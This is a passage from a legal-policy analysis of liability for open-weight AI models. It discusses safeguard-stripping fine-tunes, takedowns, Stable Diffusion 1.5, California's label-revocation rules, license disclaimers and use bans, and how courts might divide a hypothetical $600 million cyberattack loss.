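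But common practice isn't conclusive. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug company liable after barges sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Hostile fine-tuning tests may now be in the position that radios were in then. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the industry had no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights. A developer could fairly say that two companies' tests do not make a custom. The victim would answer that the precaution was well known and feasible. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang had already recommended misuse evaluations, data filtering and staged release in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024).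 OpenAI then showed how to test a model with hostile fine-tuning, and the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework recommended the test to other developers.

The cost of testing would matter as well. On the earlier figures, publishing the hypothetical model's weights added $6 million in expected harm. A $20,000 test, the price of the small firm's fine-tune, would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1-in-300 chance of preventing that harm, leaving aside the benefits lost if the developer then withheld the model. A $3 million test, within the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined, would need a better than even chance. A court could reasonably expect the cheap test from anyone releasing a $150 million model, and the expensive one only from a developer with particular reason to worry.

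Buytaert warns that if only the largest companies can meet a rule's requirements, the rule may protect them from competition without making anyone safer. A standard of care can avoid some of that by requiring more precautions for more dangerous models. A university releasing a small translation model, for example, shouldn't need a biosecurity team.

### A developer's own tests in court

Good records would help a developer that had tested carefully. OpenAI, for example, could show that it had considered hostile fine-tuning, consulted outsiders and found that the model modified this way stayed below its danger threshold. Its comparison with other open models would also support an argument that the attacker could have used a different one.

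A victim's lawyer would use the same records against OpenAI, asking why it rejected eight of METR's recommendations, how it set its thresholds and why it assumed an attacker with only a few million dollars. American courts usually let claimants demand relevant internal documents before trial, so OpenAI might have to disclose thresholds it had kept from the public. Some of the rejections might not matter, because METR classed most of its proposals as less than urgent and a developer isn't careless every time it declines advice.

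If a test result is bad and the developer publishes the weights without changing anything, its own report would be evidence that it foresaw the danger, and proof that it consciously ignored the risk could expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan doubts that judges can remove this disincentive to investigate. But if juries came to regard these tests as ordinary care, a developer that refused to run them would also risk liability.

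### Fine-tuning on the developer's own machines

A developer that sells fine-tuning as a hosted service can take precautions after modification too. Thinking Machines, which runs such a service called Tinker, says it can monitor use, maintain safeguards and cut off access. Customers can still do more damage by fine-tuning a model than by only sending it requests.

On Buytaert's principle, this developer should bear more responsibility than one that tested its weights properly before publishing them, because it still controls the altered copy. If the small firm in the invented case had used a hosted service, the developer could have checked whether the new version still refused harmful requests before anyone used it. It could also have shut that version down when the attack began, and might have identified the attacker from its records.

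## Duties after a harmful modified version circulates

A developer that has published a model's weights can't switch off a dangerous copy held by someone else, and SB 1047 would not have required it to. It can still take several useful steps, though few American laws require them.

Suppose that in the invented case a stranger writes to the original developer 30 days after the small firm put its version online. The stranger explains that this version no longer refuses anything and includes a link to it. The $600 million attack is still months away.

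### What the developer can do

The cheapest step is to tell the firm. If it removed the safeguards by accident, it may take its version down the same day.

If the firm doesn't answer, the developer can ask the hub to remove the file. Srikumar and colleagues list what a hub can do to people who break its rules, such as warning them, suspending their accounts, or making their models harder to find in searches. They add that a hub enforces its rules through user accounts, so it has more power over people who upload models than over people who download them. The developer has little power to force a removal. If its license allowed the firm to modify and republish the model, the developer can't claim that the copy infringes its rights, and the hub can refuse the request.

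Removing a harmful model from a hub can prevent most downloads even after some people have copies. If 100 people a day download the firm's version and the hub removes it after 30 days, the hub can't delete the 3,000 copies already downloaded. But at the same rate, removal would prevent another 33,500 downloads by the end of the first year, about 92% of that year's total, unless one of the 3,000 people uploads the file again under another name. Removal works best against people who can't strip a model's safeguards themselves and have to use whatever they find by searching.

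A public warning reaches some people who already have the file, but only the honest ones will act on it, and criminals can learn from it which version to look for. Privately warning security agencies, or the operators of systems that the model can attack, avoids most of that problem.

The developer could also stop distributing the base model. This would not affect the firm's version, which no longer depends on the original, and it would deprive everyone else who wants the model. It makes sense mainly if the developer learns from the stranger's message that the base model is more dangerous than it had thought.

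After an attack, the developer can't see who runs a downloaded copy, but it may be able to tell investigators which release a recovered file came from. This is more likely if it marked the weights with what Srikumar and colleagues call a fingerprint, though they warn that a determined adversary may remove the mark. Identifying the attacker could help the victim recover some money, but it would not take any copies out of circulation.

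Finally, the developer can make its next model safer, although people who preferred the dangerous one will keep it. Some companies may worry that an improvement admits they were careless with the last model, but American courts generally don't let claimants use a later repair to prove negligence.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The history of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, shows how several of these steps work in practice. In October 2022 Runway, which had helped develop the model, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Others soon fine-tuned Stable Diffusion models to imitate particular people, which can take as few as 20 pictures.

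In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models that imitate real people, built on Stable Diffusion and other image generators. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the models imitated women, and many were meant for making sexual images. In a study of child sexual abuse imagery, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that users of a single dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. That count doesn't show which model produced each image, but the charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed to make such images offline.

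Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing behind Stable Diffusion, responded by filtering adult images out of the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users disliked the result and stayed with version 1.5.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the public list of image links from which Stable Diffusion's developers had drawn their training data. Outside organizations confirmed about 1,000 of them. The fine-tuners may therefore not have been the only source of the problem. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures, where feasible.

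LAION, the group that published the list, withdrew it at once and issued a cleaned version in August 2024. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face the same month, eight months after Thiel's report, and said this was a planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained. Another account soon posted a copy there.

Sites that host models had similar trouble. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models made to depict real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media then found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them.

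Lawmakers focused on the images and the people who spread them. In 2024 California extended its child-pornography laws to AI-generated images. The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, gave platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person it depicts. Neither law required the developers of the underlying models to do anything. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of "nudification" sites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Citing that lawsuit, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) reported that people visited such sites over 200 million times in the first half of 2024. The committee blamed open-source models for making the technology cheaper and easier to get.

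Runway removed the model 22 months after its release, when thousands of derivatives no longer depended on Runway's page, so the removal does not show what prompt action could have done. A duty to act on Thiel's report might have brought the removal forward by eight months, but that would still have been more than a year after the release.

### The duty to warn after a sale

American product law deals with a similar problem, such as whether a company that learns two years after selling a saw that the blade guard cracks in cold weather should tell the saw's owners.

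The volume on product liability in the Restatement (Third) of Torts makes the seller liable if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. It considers whether:

- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk
- the seller can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk
- a warning can reach them, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them

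The Restatement does not generally require a recall unless the government orders one. California is stricter. Its standard jury instructions let a jury find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or repair a product if a reasonable manufacturer would have done so.

The Restatement covers businesses that distribute products without selling them, so the fact that a model is free to download is probably not the main obstacle to applying this rule, though a court would still have to count the model as a product. A harder objection is that the firm created the danger by removing the model's safeguards, whereas the saw was defective when it left the factory.

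In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), a meat grinder badly injured a teenage grocery employee after the store had removed its safety guard. The manufacturer knew that many customers took the guard off. New York's highest court held that such a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn, even if the alteration defeated a claim that the machine's design was defective. Original AI developers likewise know that people remove their models' safeguards.

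But the employee could have read a label on the grinder, whereas the victim of the cyberattack will never see a warning attached to a model, and the attacker wants the version without safeguards. The Restatement's conditions fit much better for a warning to the small firm and its ordinary customers, who may be running an unsafe model without knowing it. They also fit a warning to the operators of a system the model is known to be able to attack.

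Even then, the victim would have to prove that action on day 30 would have prevented the loss. If the attacker downloaded the firm's version on day 10, a takedown would have made no difference. If the attacker downloaded it on day 200, the victim has a good argument, unless another model would have worked equally well for the attacker.

### California's license-revocation rule

California requires one response in a narrow set of cases. Its AI Transparency Act, which began as California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), became operative on August 2, 2026. It requires large providers to put a "latent disclosure" in the images, video and audio their systems generate. This is a hidden, machine-readable label with details such as the provider's name, the system's version and the time of creation. The Act doesn't require labels on text.

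Under the California AI Transparency Act, a provider that licenses its system must require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to add the label. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that a provider must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled this ability. The licensee must then stop using the system. A provider that breaks the Act owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a licensee keeps using the system after revocation, the Act provides only for a court order and legal costs, unless the licensee is also a provider.

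The rule applies when labels are missing, whether or not the modified model causes harm. The original developer would have no duty under this rule to revoke anything if a fine-tuner trained an image model to undress people's classmates but left the labels working, though it would if the fine-tuner made harmless cartoons without labels. The rule would not apply in the invented case because the small firm modified a model that writes text and code.

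### Whether anyone can revoke an open license

In June 2026 GitHub, the code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in objecting to the revocation rule. They argued that open-source licenses are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable so that people can safely build on one another's work. Slater makes the same point about software in general, where everyone who has downloaded a program keeps their permission even if its author changes course. The coalition proposed following an EU code of practice, under which it would be enough to tell downstream users about good practice in the documentation.

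Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, called this misdirection. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) argued that the widely used AI systems run on proprietary software and aren't open source, and that GitHub had not named one that the rule would obstruct. Simple permissive licenses also let anyone who redistributes the software add their own terms. The GPL, the best-known license requiring modified versions to stay free, ends automatically for anyone who violates it.

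Kühn is right that a developer can write a termination clause into its next license, but that doesn't help with models already released without one. Black Forest Labs, for example, published an image model called FLUX.1 schnell in 2024 under the Apache license, which is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. That holds even though, as Kühn could fairly point out, the model isn't fully open source because the company kept its training data.

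Kühn's argument about the GPL is weaker. The license's termination rule applies to breaches of its own terms, and disabling a label isn't one. A reader made this point in a reply to the Software Freedom Conservancy, adding that a developer who terminated the license anyway would be the one breaking it. Kühn also cites a GPL clause that bars people from distributing a program if they can't meet both the license terms and their other legal obligations. A developer in that position would have to stop distributing its model altogether, which is close to what the coalition fears.

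Revoking a license also does little about copies that other people hold. Under the common open licenses, each recipient gets permission directly from the original developer, so if the developer ended the small firm's license, the firm's 3,000 downloaders would keep theirs. Srikumar and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 workshop that GitHub co-hosted, suggested that developers decide in advance when to change a license to prohibit further use. They conceded, however, that developers couldn't effectively shut down what others had built.

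### What SB 1000 proposed and became

Becker's amending bill, SB 1000, went through several versions in 2026. An early version would have cut the revocation deadline from 96 hours to 48, according to *SB 1000 (Becker)*, a California Legislature analysis written for the Senate. The June 9 version raised it to 72 hours and made many other changes.

| | Act before SB 1000 | SB 1000, June 9 draft |
|---|---|---|
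| Providers covered | Over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Any size, if the system is publicly accessible in California |
| Trigger | Provider knows a licensee has disabled the label | Provider knows an "identifiable" licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies |
| Deadline | 96 hours | 72 hours |
| What the licensee must stop | Using the system | Using it or making it available, including copies and modified versions |
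| Duty to monitor licensees | Not mentioned | Expressly none |

The ban on making the system available was the most useful change, because a fine-tuner that publishes a model without labels does more damage by distributing it than by using it. But the draft required the provider to terminate only the license of the licensee that had modified the system, so people who downloaded the altered copy and changed nothing would have kept their permission.

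On August 17, WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with video evidence, urged legislators to keep the termination clause. It argued that once a licensee strips out the labels, only termination can stop that licensee from continuing without consequence. It also reported that files often lose this kind of label through ordinary cropping and re-encoding, which are among the most common causes and which terminating a model license wouldn't prevent.

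Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30, and it took effect immediately. The National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) confirms that the act dropped the million-user threshold. It also describes an exemption until 2029 for systems designed mainly as assistive technology, whereas the June draft had only required their labels to identify them as assistive technology. The summary doesn't mention license termination, so the June draft's clause on it shows what legislators considered but not necessarily what they enacted.

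Removing the threshold probably matters more than the deadline. GitHub had argued that revocation was unnecessary because the law already applied to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. That argument was weak while small fine-tuners were exempt. Now a fine-tuner that offers an image model to the public in California is probably a provider itself, and the state can pursue it directly. Revocation would still matter for a licensee that ran the altered model privately and posted unlabelled pictures.

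Hubs will soon have a duty as well. From January 1, 2027, California's *AB 853* will bar platforms that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering one that doesn't add the required labels. This weakens WITNESS's claim that termination is the only tool. It also makes the developer's letter more effective, because a hub that has received a specific, credible report can hardly deny knowing. A legislature could use the same design to require hubs to remove models built for sexual images of real people.

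### Developers who would rather not know

If a duty applies only to violations a company knows about, the company has a reason not to look for them. Suppose one provider searches the hubs every week and finds 40 identifiable licensees that have disabled its labels. It revokes their licenses, but ten days late. If each license counts as a separate violation, it owes 40 × 10 × $5,000, or $2 million. A competitor that never searches owes nothing. The June draft stated that providers needn't monitor or investigate, which would have made not searching even safer.

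There are decent reasons not to require monitoring. Developers can't see what happens on other people's computers, and few users would want them to. Srikumar and colleagues note that even reviewing public information takes ongoing resources. A volunteer project can't inspect every derivative of its model, and a legal duty to do so might lead it to stop publishing.

Courts partly address this through the doctrine of willful blindness. In Global-Tech v. SEB, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Under that test, a developer that closed its reporting address after the first report of harm would count as knowing about the harm, but one that never opened an address might not.

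The product-law standard, under which a seller is responsible for what it reasonably should know, is better. It needn't require a developer to inspect every copy. A company that spends $150 million on a model can afford to publish an address for reports, read them, and occasionally search the main hubs for versions of its model advertised as lacking safeguards. A university lab might only have to publish the address. In the invented case, the stranger's message would count as notice from the day it arrived, even if nobody at the company opened it.

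## Whether license terms protect the original developer

A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach a license setting the terms for their use. Developers try to protect themselves through a disclaimer, in which they decline to promise that the model works or to pay for any damage it does, and an acceptable-use policy, which lists prohibited uses. Neither is much of a defense against a claim by someone who never agreed to the license, though either side may be able to cite a ban on a particular use as evidence.

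### What the licenses contain

The MIT license provides software "as is", "without warranty of any kind", and disclaims the developers' liability "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". The Apache 2.0 license has a similar disclaimer, but it limits only what contributors owe "to You", meaning whoever uses the license's permissions, and it makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for "deliberate and grossly negligent acts". Neither license restricts what people may use the software for.

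Meta's Llama licenses contain a disclaimer and require users to follow an acceptable-use policy. The Llama 2 policy forbids using the model to violate "the law or others' rights" (quoted in Henderson and Lemley, 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*). Later Llama policies also forbid intentionally removing safety measures. Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) put the list of bans in the license itself. The RAIL for an early Stable Diffusion model, for example, bars using it "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation".

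Most popular models have no acceptable-use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found 223 under Apache 2.0, 63 under MIT, and only 106 with an acceptable-use policy. Among recent releases, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Small, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the newer Qwen text models use Apache 2.0 or MIT, while Llama 4 has Meta's own license. The source for these releases is a personal blog post, tianpan.co's *Open-Weight Licenses Are a Compliance Minefield Your Team Hasn't Mapped*, which is weaker evidence than the count. However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that use policies gained on unrestricted licenses in 2025, by share of downloads.

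A developer can't easily combine a standard open license with a ban on certain uses. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, publishes a usage policy for its models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, and neither the license nor the models' documentation mentions the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad permission and its complete list of conditions for redistribution together rule out a separate ban.

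### Whom a disclaimer binds

A license in which the user promises not to sue may protect the original developer if the model harms that user. It has no effect on claims by other people the model harms, because they never agreed to give up anything.

A disclaimer works the same way. If the small firm in the invented case loses customers because the base model was unreliable, the developer can point to the license that the firm accepted. The developer probably needs the disclaimer less than it thinks, since the firm paid nothing for the model and negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. The victim of the cyberattack never accepted a license. The MIT license purports to rule out liability to anybody, but it can't cancel the rights of people who didn't agree to it.

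The law limits what a disclaimer can excuse, even when people accept it. California's Civil Code, for instance, does not let people use contracts to escape responsibility for their own fraud, willful injury or violations of law.

It is also unclear how many fine-tuners have seen the disclaimer they supposedly accepted. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models on Hugging Face labeled with a permissive license (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). Only 171 came with the full license text, which contains the disclaimer. The rest had a label, often just a tag on the model's page. The researchers were mainly worried that people might lack valid permission to reuse the models, but the missing text matters for disclaimers too. A developer could fairly answer that a software company knows what "MIT" means and can find the text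 in seconds, though this is less convincing against a hobbyist.

### A use ban as evidence

In a negligence case, the developer would present its use policy as a precaution. That argument is reasonable for users who have something to lose by breaching the policy. If a hospital's lawyers notice that a license bars medical advice, the hospital will probably choose another model. But the policy won't deter somebody planning a $600 million cyberattack.

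The developer might also argue that whoever broke the license terms should take the blame. OpenAI made a similar argument in February 2024, when it asked a court to dismiss a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times. Henderson and Lemley quote its claim that ChatGPT had reproduced articles only in response to "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use". OpenAI was blaming the party suing it, but a cyberattack victim hasn't broken any terms, so the developer would have to blame the attacker. The court would then again have to decide whether a later crime breaks the chain of causation.

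The victim would use the same policy to show that the developer had foreseen the misuse, since a company that bans cyberattacks can hardly claim that it never thought of them. But the ban is weak evidence, because the large developers all ban much the same things. Henderson and Lemley found bans on violence, harassment and privacy violations in the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. A standard ban doesn't show that the developer knew its own model was good at breaking into networks, but a test that found this ability would.

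A ban that nobody enforces may not count as a precaution. If a hotel puts up a "no diving" sign but its lifeguards let guests dive all summer, a jury is unlikely to give the sign much weight. Henderson and Lemley report that models would give medical, financial and legal advice even though their makers' policies restricted it. A developer that thought a use risky enough to prohibit but did not train its model to refuse it could look worse than one with no policy.

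Developers of open weights have an excuse for weak enforcement, since they can't see what people do with downloaded copies. But they know this when they publish, so they can't reasonably treat a ban in the license as a substitute for testing the model, or for keeping it private if the tests go badly.

### Whether a developer could enforce its ban

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that most of these bans would hold up in court. Their argument begins with copyright, which is largely what makes open-source licenses enforceable. Anyone who copies code without meeting its license's conditions infringes the author's copyright, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2008 that authors can sue on this basis. Model weights probably don't qualify for copyright, because an automated process produces them and American copyright requires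 a human author. They are also arguably a functional object, which copyright doesn't protect. The software that runs a model may qualify, but users can replace it easily. If the developer has no copyright in the weights, people don't need its permission to copy them, so it can't make permission depend on how they use the model.

The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, though a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Users who download Llama from Meta's official page have to click to accept the terms, and American courts usually enforce terms accepted that way. But people often re-upload open models elsewhere without that step, and whoever downloads one of those copies has made no agreement with the original developer.

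Federal copyright law can also defeat contract claims through preemption, which overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how broadly preemption applies. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms packaged with a software product, reasoning that a contract between two parties is different from a copyright, and many courts have followed it. Courts in some other regions have recently been more willing to override such contracts. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on using a model to build competing products to be the most vulnerable to preemption. A narrow ban on something far removed from copying, such as making a weapon, is more likely to survive.

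They also reject the idea that removing a model's safeguards is hacking. The federal computer-crime law punishes people who get into parts of a system that are closed to them, and a person who has downloaded the weights already has the whole model.

As of December 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Stable Diffusion's license banned harassment, but the model was widely used to make fake sexual images. The only civil suit they cite over such images is the San Francisco city attorney's case against nudification sites. Developers of closed models can enforce their terms without a court. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

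Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should ban harmful uses directly, so that nobody has to rely on a company's private terms. They acknowledge that such bans might cover less than private terms do, because a company can forbid its users to produce hate speech or disinformation that the First Amendment might stop a legislature from banning.

Chae and colleagues accept most of these doubts but recommend new licenses written for open weights, with standard use policies built in. These would end the conflict with Apache 2.0 and give users clearer notice, but they would not give developers a copyright they lack or bind anyone who received a copy without agreeing to the license.

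### How long the terms stay attached

That last problem is common. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains in which a GitHub project used a Hugging Face model trained on a Hugging Face dataset, and compared the license labels at each step. When a model had a specialized AI license, such as Llama's or a RAIL, 4.2% of the steps from model to application kept that kind of label, and 77.9% led to an application with a permissive label such as MIT. Of the 321 applications in the sample that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with a RAIL, and had a recognizable license, 314 had dropped the RAIL label. Permissive labels survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time.

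These figures probably overstate how often the restrictions themselves disappear. A project's label may describe only its own code. If the project has the user's computer download StarCoder from Hugging Face, StarCoder's page there still shows the original license. However, a person who looks only at the application would usually see no ban. The sample also leaves out the 93% of Hugging Face models that don't declare their training data.

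The study doesn't follow a base model through successive fine-tunes, as happens in the invented case. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026), which covers 908,449 models with known relatives, comes closer. It reports that half of the models derived directly from Google's Gemma family had lost their license information. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the agreement. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* also found that licenses tended to become more permissive from one generation of models to the next, even where the original license forbade it.

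Less popular models often have no license information to begin with. Chae and colleagues found an explicit license on 85% of their 500 popular models, whereas *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found one for only 41% of 317,133 models.

A developer that knows these figures would have trouble convincing a jury that it relied on its use ban to restrain people who got the model through several rounds of copying.

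### Contracts that move the cost to someone else

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature sent to the governor would have voided any contract term that sought to "waive, preclude, or burden the enforcement" of liability for violating the act. It would also have voided any term that shifted that liability to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products, even if that person had knowingly agreed to it.

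The first part would have done little, because only the attorney general could sue over the safety duties and a user's waiver doesn't bind the state. The second part would have mattered more, because it would have stopped a developer from paying a penalty and then using its license to recover the money from a fine-tuner. But the clause covered only liability under the act, so a developer that lost an ordinary negligence case could still have tried to pass on that cost by contract. License terms banning certain uses would also have remained legal.

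The bill also directed courts to disregard the separation between affiliated companies if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to limit liability, and this would have frustrated recovery. A developer could not have counted on avoiding payment by releasing its models through a subsidiary with no money.

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from using contracts with the businesses that deploy their systems to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability.

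Contracts usually pass on a loss through an indemnity, a promise to repay somebody else's legal costs. Meta's Llama licenses require anyone who uses or distributes the model to indemnify Meta against third-party claims that arise from doing so. The Apache license's indemnity is much narrower and applies only when someone who redistributes the software offers their own warranty or takes on extra liability.

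An indemnity lets the developer recover from the fine-tuner what it has to pay a victim, but only up to what the fine-tuner can pay. It doesn't reduce what the victim can claim from the developer. If a court ordered the developer to pay all $600 million and the small firm had $200,000 left, the developer would recover about three cents for every $100. Requiring the firm to buy insurance would not help much, since no insurer would sell it $600 million of cover at a price that made sense for a $20,000 project.

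Indemnities are more useful against large companies, which can pay and often negotiate their contracts. In an open-weight license, an indemnity gives companies and universities with money a reason to avoid the model, while a fine-tuner with nothing to lose can agree to it freely.

### The invented case under two licenses

Suppose first that the original developer published its $150 million model under Apache 2.0, with no use ban. The license's disclaimer probably prevents the small firm from recovering its own losses from the developer, but it doesn't bind the victim. The victim's case depends on what the developer did before release and whether that made a difference to the attack.

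Popular open models have millions of downloads, so the victim may also be a licensee. Suppose the victim is a retailer that downloaded the same base model a year earlier to sort customers' e-mails. The developer could argue that the retailer had accepted the license's limit on liability for damages arising from use of the model. The retailer would answer that the loss came from the attacker's use, not its own, and courts tend to read such waivers narrowly. The retailer has the better argument under the Apache license. Under the MIT license, whose wording "other dealings in the software" is broader, the developer's argument would be a little stronger.

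Suppose the developer had used a license like Llama's. The firm would have clicked to accept a ban on cyberattacks, a ban on deliberately removing safeguards, a duty to pass the terms on, and an indemnity. If it removed the safeguards by accident, it would have broken neither ban. If it published its version without the license, it would have broken the duty to pass the terms on, but the developer would collect almost nothing by suing. The attacker, who downloaded the file from the firm's page, may never have seen the terms and certainly didn't follow them. The license would not change the victim's claim against the developer.

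The choice of license changes the evidence about the developer's conduct after release. Thirty days after the firm published its version, a stranger wrote to the developer about it. Under Apache, if the firm had kept to the license, the developer could only ask it to take the file down. Under the stricter license, the developer could demand that the firm restore the missing terms or stop distributing the model. If the developer did so promptly, the license helped it take care. If it ignored the message, the victim's lawyer could show the jury that the developer had reserved a power and never used it, and the developer might be worse off than under Apache.

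## Dividing liability between the original developer and the fine-tuner

Suppose a jury in the hypothetical cyberattack case finds that the original developer was careless to publish its weights, that the small firm was careless with its fine-tune, and that each helped cause the $600 million loss. The court still needs a rule for who pays how much, and the choice of rule can shift hundreds of millions of dollars from one party to another.

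How to divide liability matters more now that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. She also quotes Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, who calls it "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility.

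### Four ways to divide $600 million

Juries usually express fault in percentages. Suppose this one puts 20% on the original developer, 50% on the small firm and 30% on the attacker. The firm has $2 million, the attacker has nothing that anyone can find, and the developer can pay the whole loss. A legislature could choose any of these rules:

- **The last modifier pays.** Whoever last changed the model owes everything, which here means the small firm.
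- **The original developer pays.** The developer owes everything, whatever anyone else did.
- **Separate shares.** Each party owes only its own percentage. Lawyers call this several liability.
- **Joint and several liability.** The victim can collect the whole loss from any party at fault, and a party that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others, if they have it.

| Rule | Developer pays | Small firm pays | Victim collects |
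|---|---|---|---|
| Last modifier pays | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Original developer pays | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |
| Separate shares | $120 million | $2 million | $122 million |
| Joint and several liability | $598 million | $2 million | $600 million |

Under separate shares the firm owes $300 million and the attacker $180 million, but together they pay only $2 million. The victim, who did nothing wrong, bears the other $478 million. Joint and several liability makes the developer cover that amount instead, so it pays almost five times its share because it has money. That is unfair to the developer, but leaving the loss with the victim is worse, since the developer at least had a chance to prevent the attack.

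The percentages are also imprecise, because jurors have no scale for comparing a careless company with a deliberate criminal. In Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter, a 1991 California case about an assault outside a bar, the jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim. If the jury here put 75% on the attacker, 20% on the small firm and 5% on the developer, the victim would collect $32 million under separate shares. Under joint and several liability, the developer would still pay $598 million.

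The apportionment volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts offers a compromise. A defendant that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. On the original percentages, the developer would owe 50%, or $300 million, and the victim would collect $302 million. This result depends on a court seeing the developer as something like the building manager who lost the master key.

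### California's rule

California uses both joint and several liability and separate shares, depending on the kind of loss. In 1986 voters passed Proposition 51, which kept joint and several liability for economic damages, such as medical bills, lost earnings, repairs and lost business, and ended it for non-economic damages, such as pain and emotional distress. (This is a different matter from the rule that limits negligence claims for purely financial loss, which decides whether the victim has a claim at all.)

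A cyberattack on a company causes almost entirely economic damage, so in California the developer would probably pay the $598 million. If the attack instead hit hospitals, and $100 million of the $600 million compensated patients for pain and distress, the developer would owe all $500 million of the economic damages but only $20 million of the non-economic damages. If the firm's $2 million went toward its own non-economic share, the victims would collect $522 million.

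California also lets a defendant that has overpaid recover from the others in proportion to fault, and since a 1983 appeals court decision, Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman, the defendants who can pay have had to split the share of one who can't. This matters a lot when the fine-tuner can pay. If a bank had done the fine-tuning instead of the small firm, the bank and the developer would split the attacker's $180 million in the ratio 50 to 20, and the developer would pay about $171 million in total and the bank about $429 million. The amount the developer pays therefore depends heavily on who modified its model, and a developer that publishes weights doesn't choose who does that.

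National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) notes that AB 316 bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in defense that it caused the harm autonomously, so neither the developer nor the fine-tuner could shift part of the liability onto the software. Defendants can still present evidence that other people, including each other, were at fault.

Other states divide losses differently. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if its share of responsibility is more than 50%. A developer found 20% responsible would owe $120 million there, so the choice between Texas and California law could change what it owes by $478 million.

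### What each rule does to incentives

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the usual argument for liability, that it rewards companies for finding and fixing risks before release. Whether it does so when others have modified the model depends on how much of the loss a company expects to pay.

On the figures used earlier, publishing the weights raised the probability of the attack from 2% to 3%. Suppose the developer could remove that extra percentage point by spending $3 million, and assume for simplicity that a victim could prove what caused the attack. The developer ought to take the precaution, because it prevents $6 million of expected harm. Under separate shares, the precaution saves the developer only 1% of $120 million, or $1.2 million, so a developer that cares only about money won't take it. Under joint and several liability, that developer will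 take it because it saves nearly $6 million.

The small firm is harder to influence. It has only $2 million to lose, so a 1% risk of ruin is an expected loss of $20,000, whether the judgment is for $3 million or $600 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Making the last modifier pay the full judgment therefore puts no more pressure on the firm here than separate shares do, and it removes all pressure from the developer.

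Making the original developer pay for everything has the opposite fault. A bank that fine-tuned the model would have no financial reason to check whether the refusals still worked, even though it could do so cheaply and the developer couldn't do so at all.

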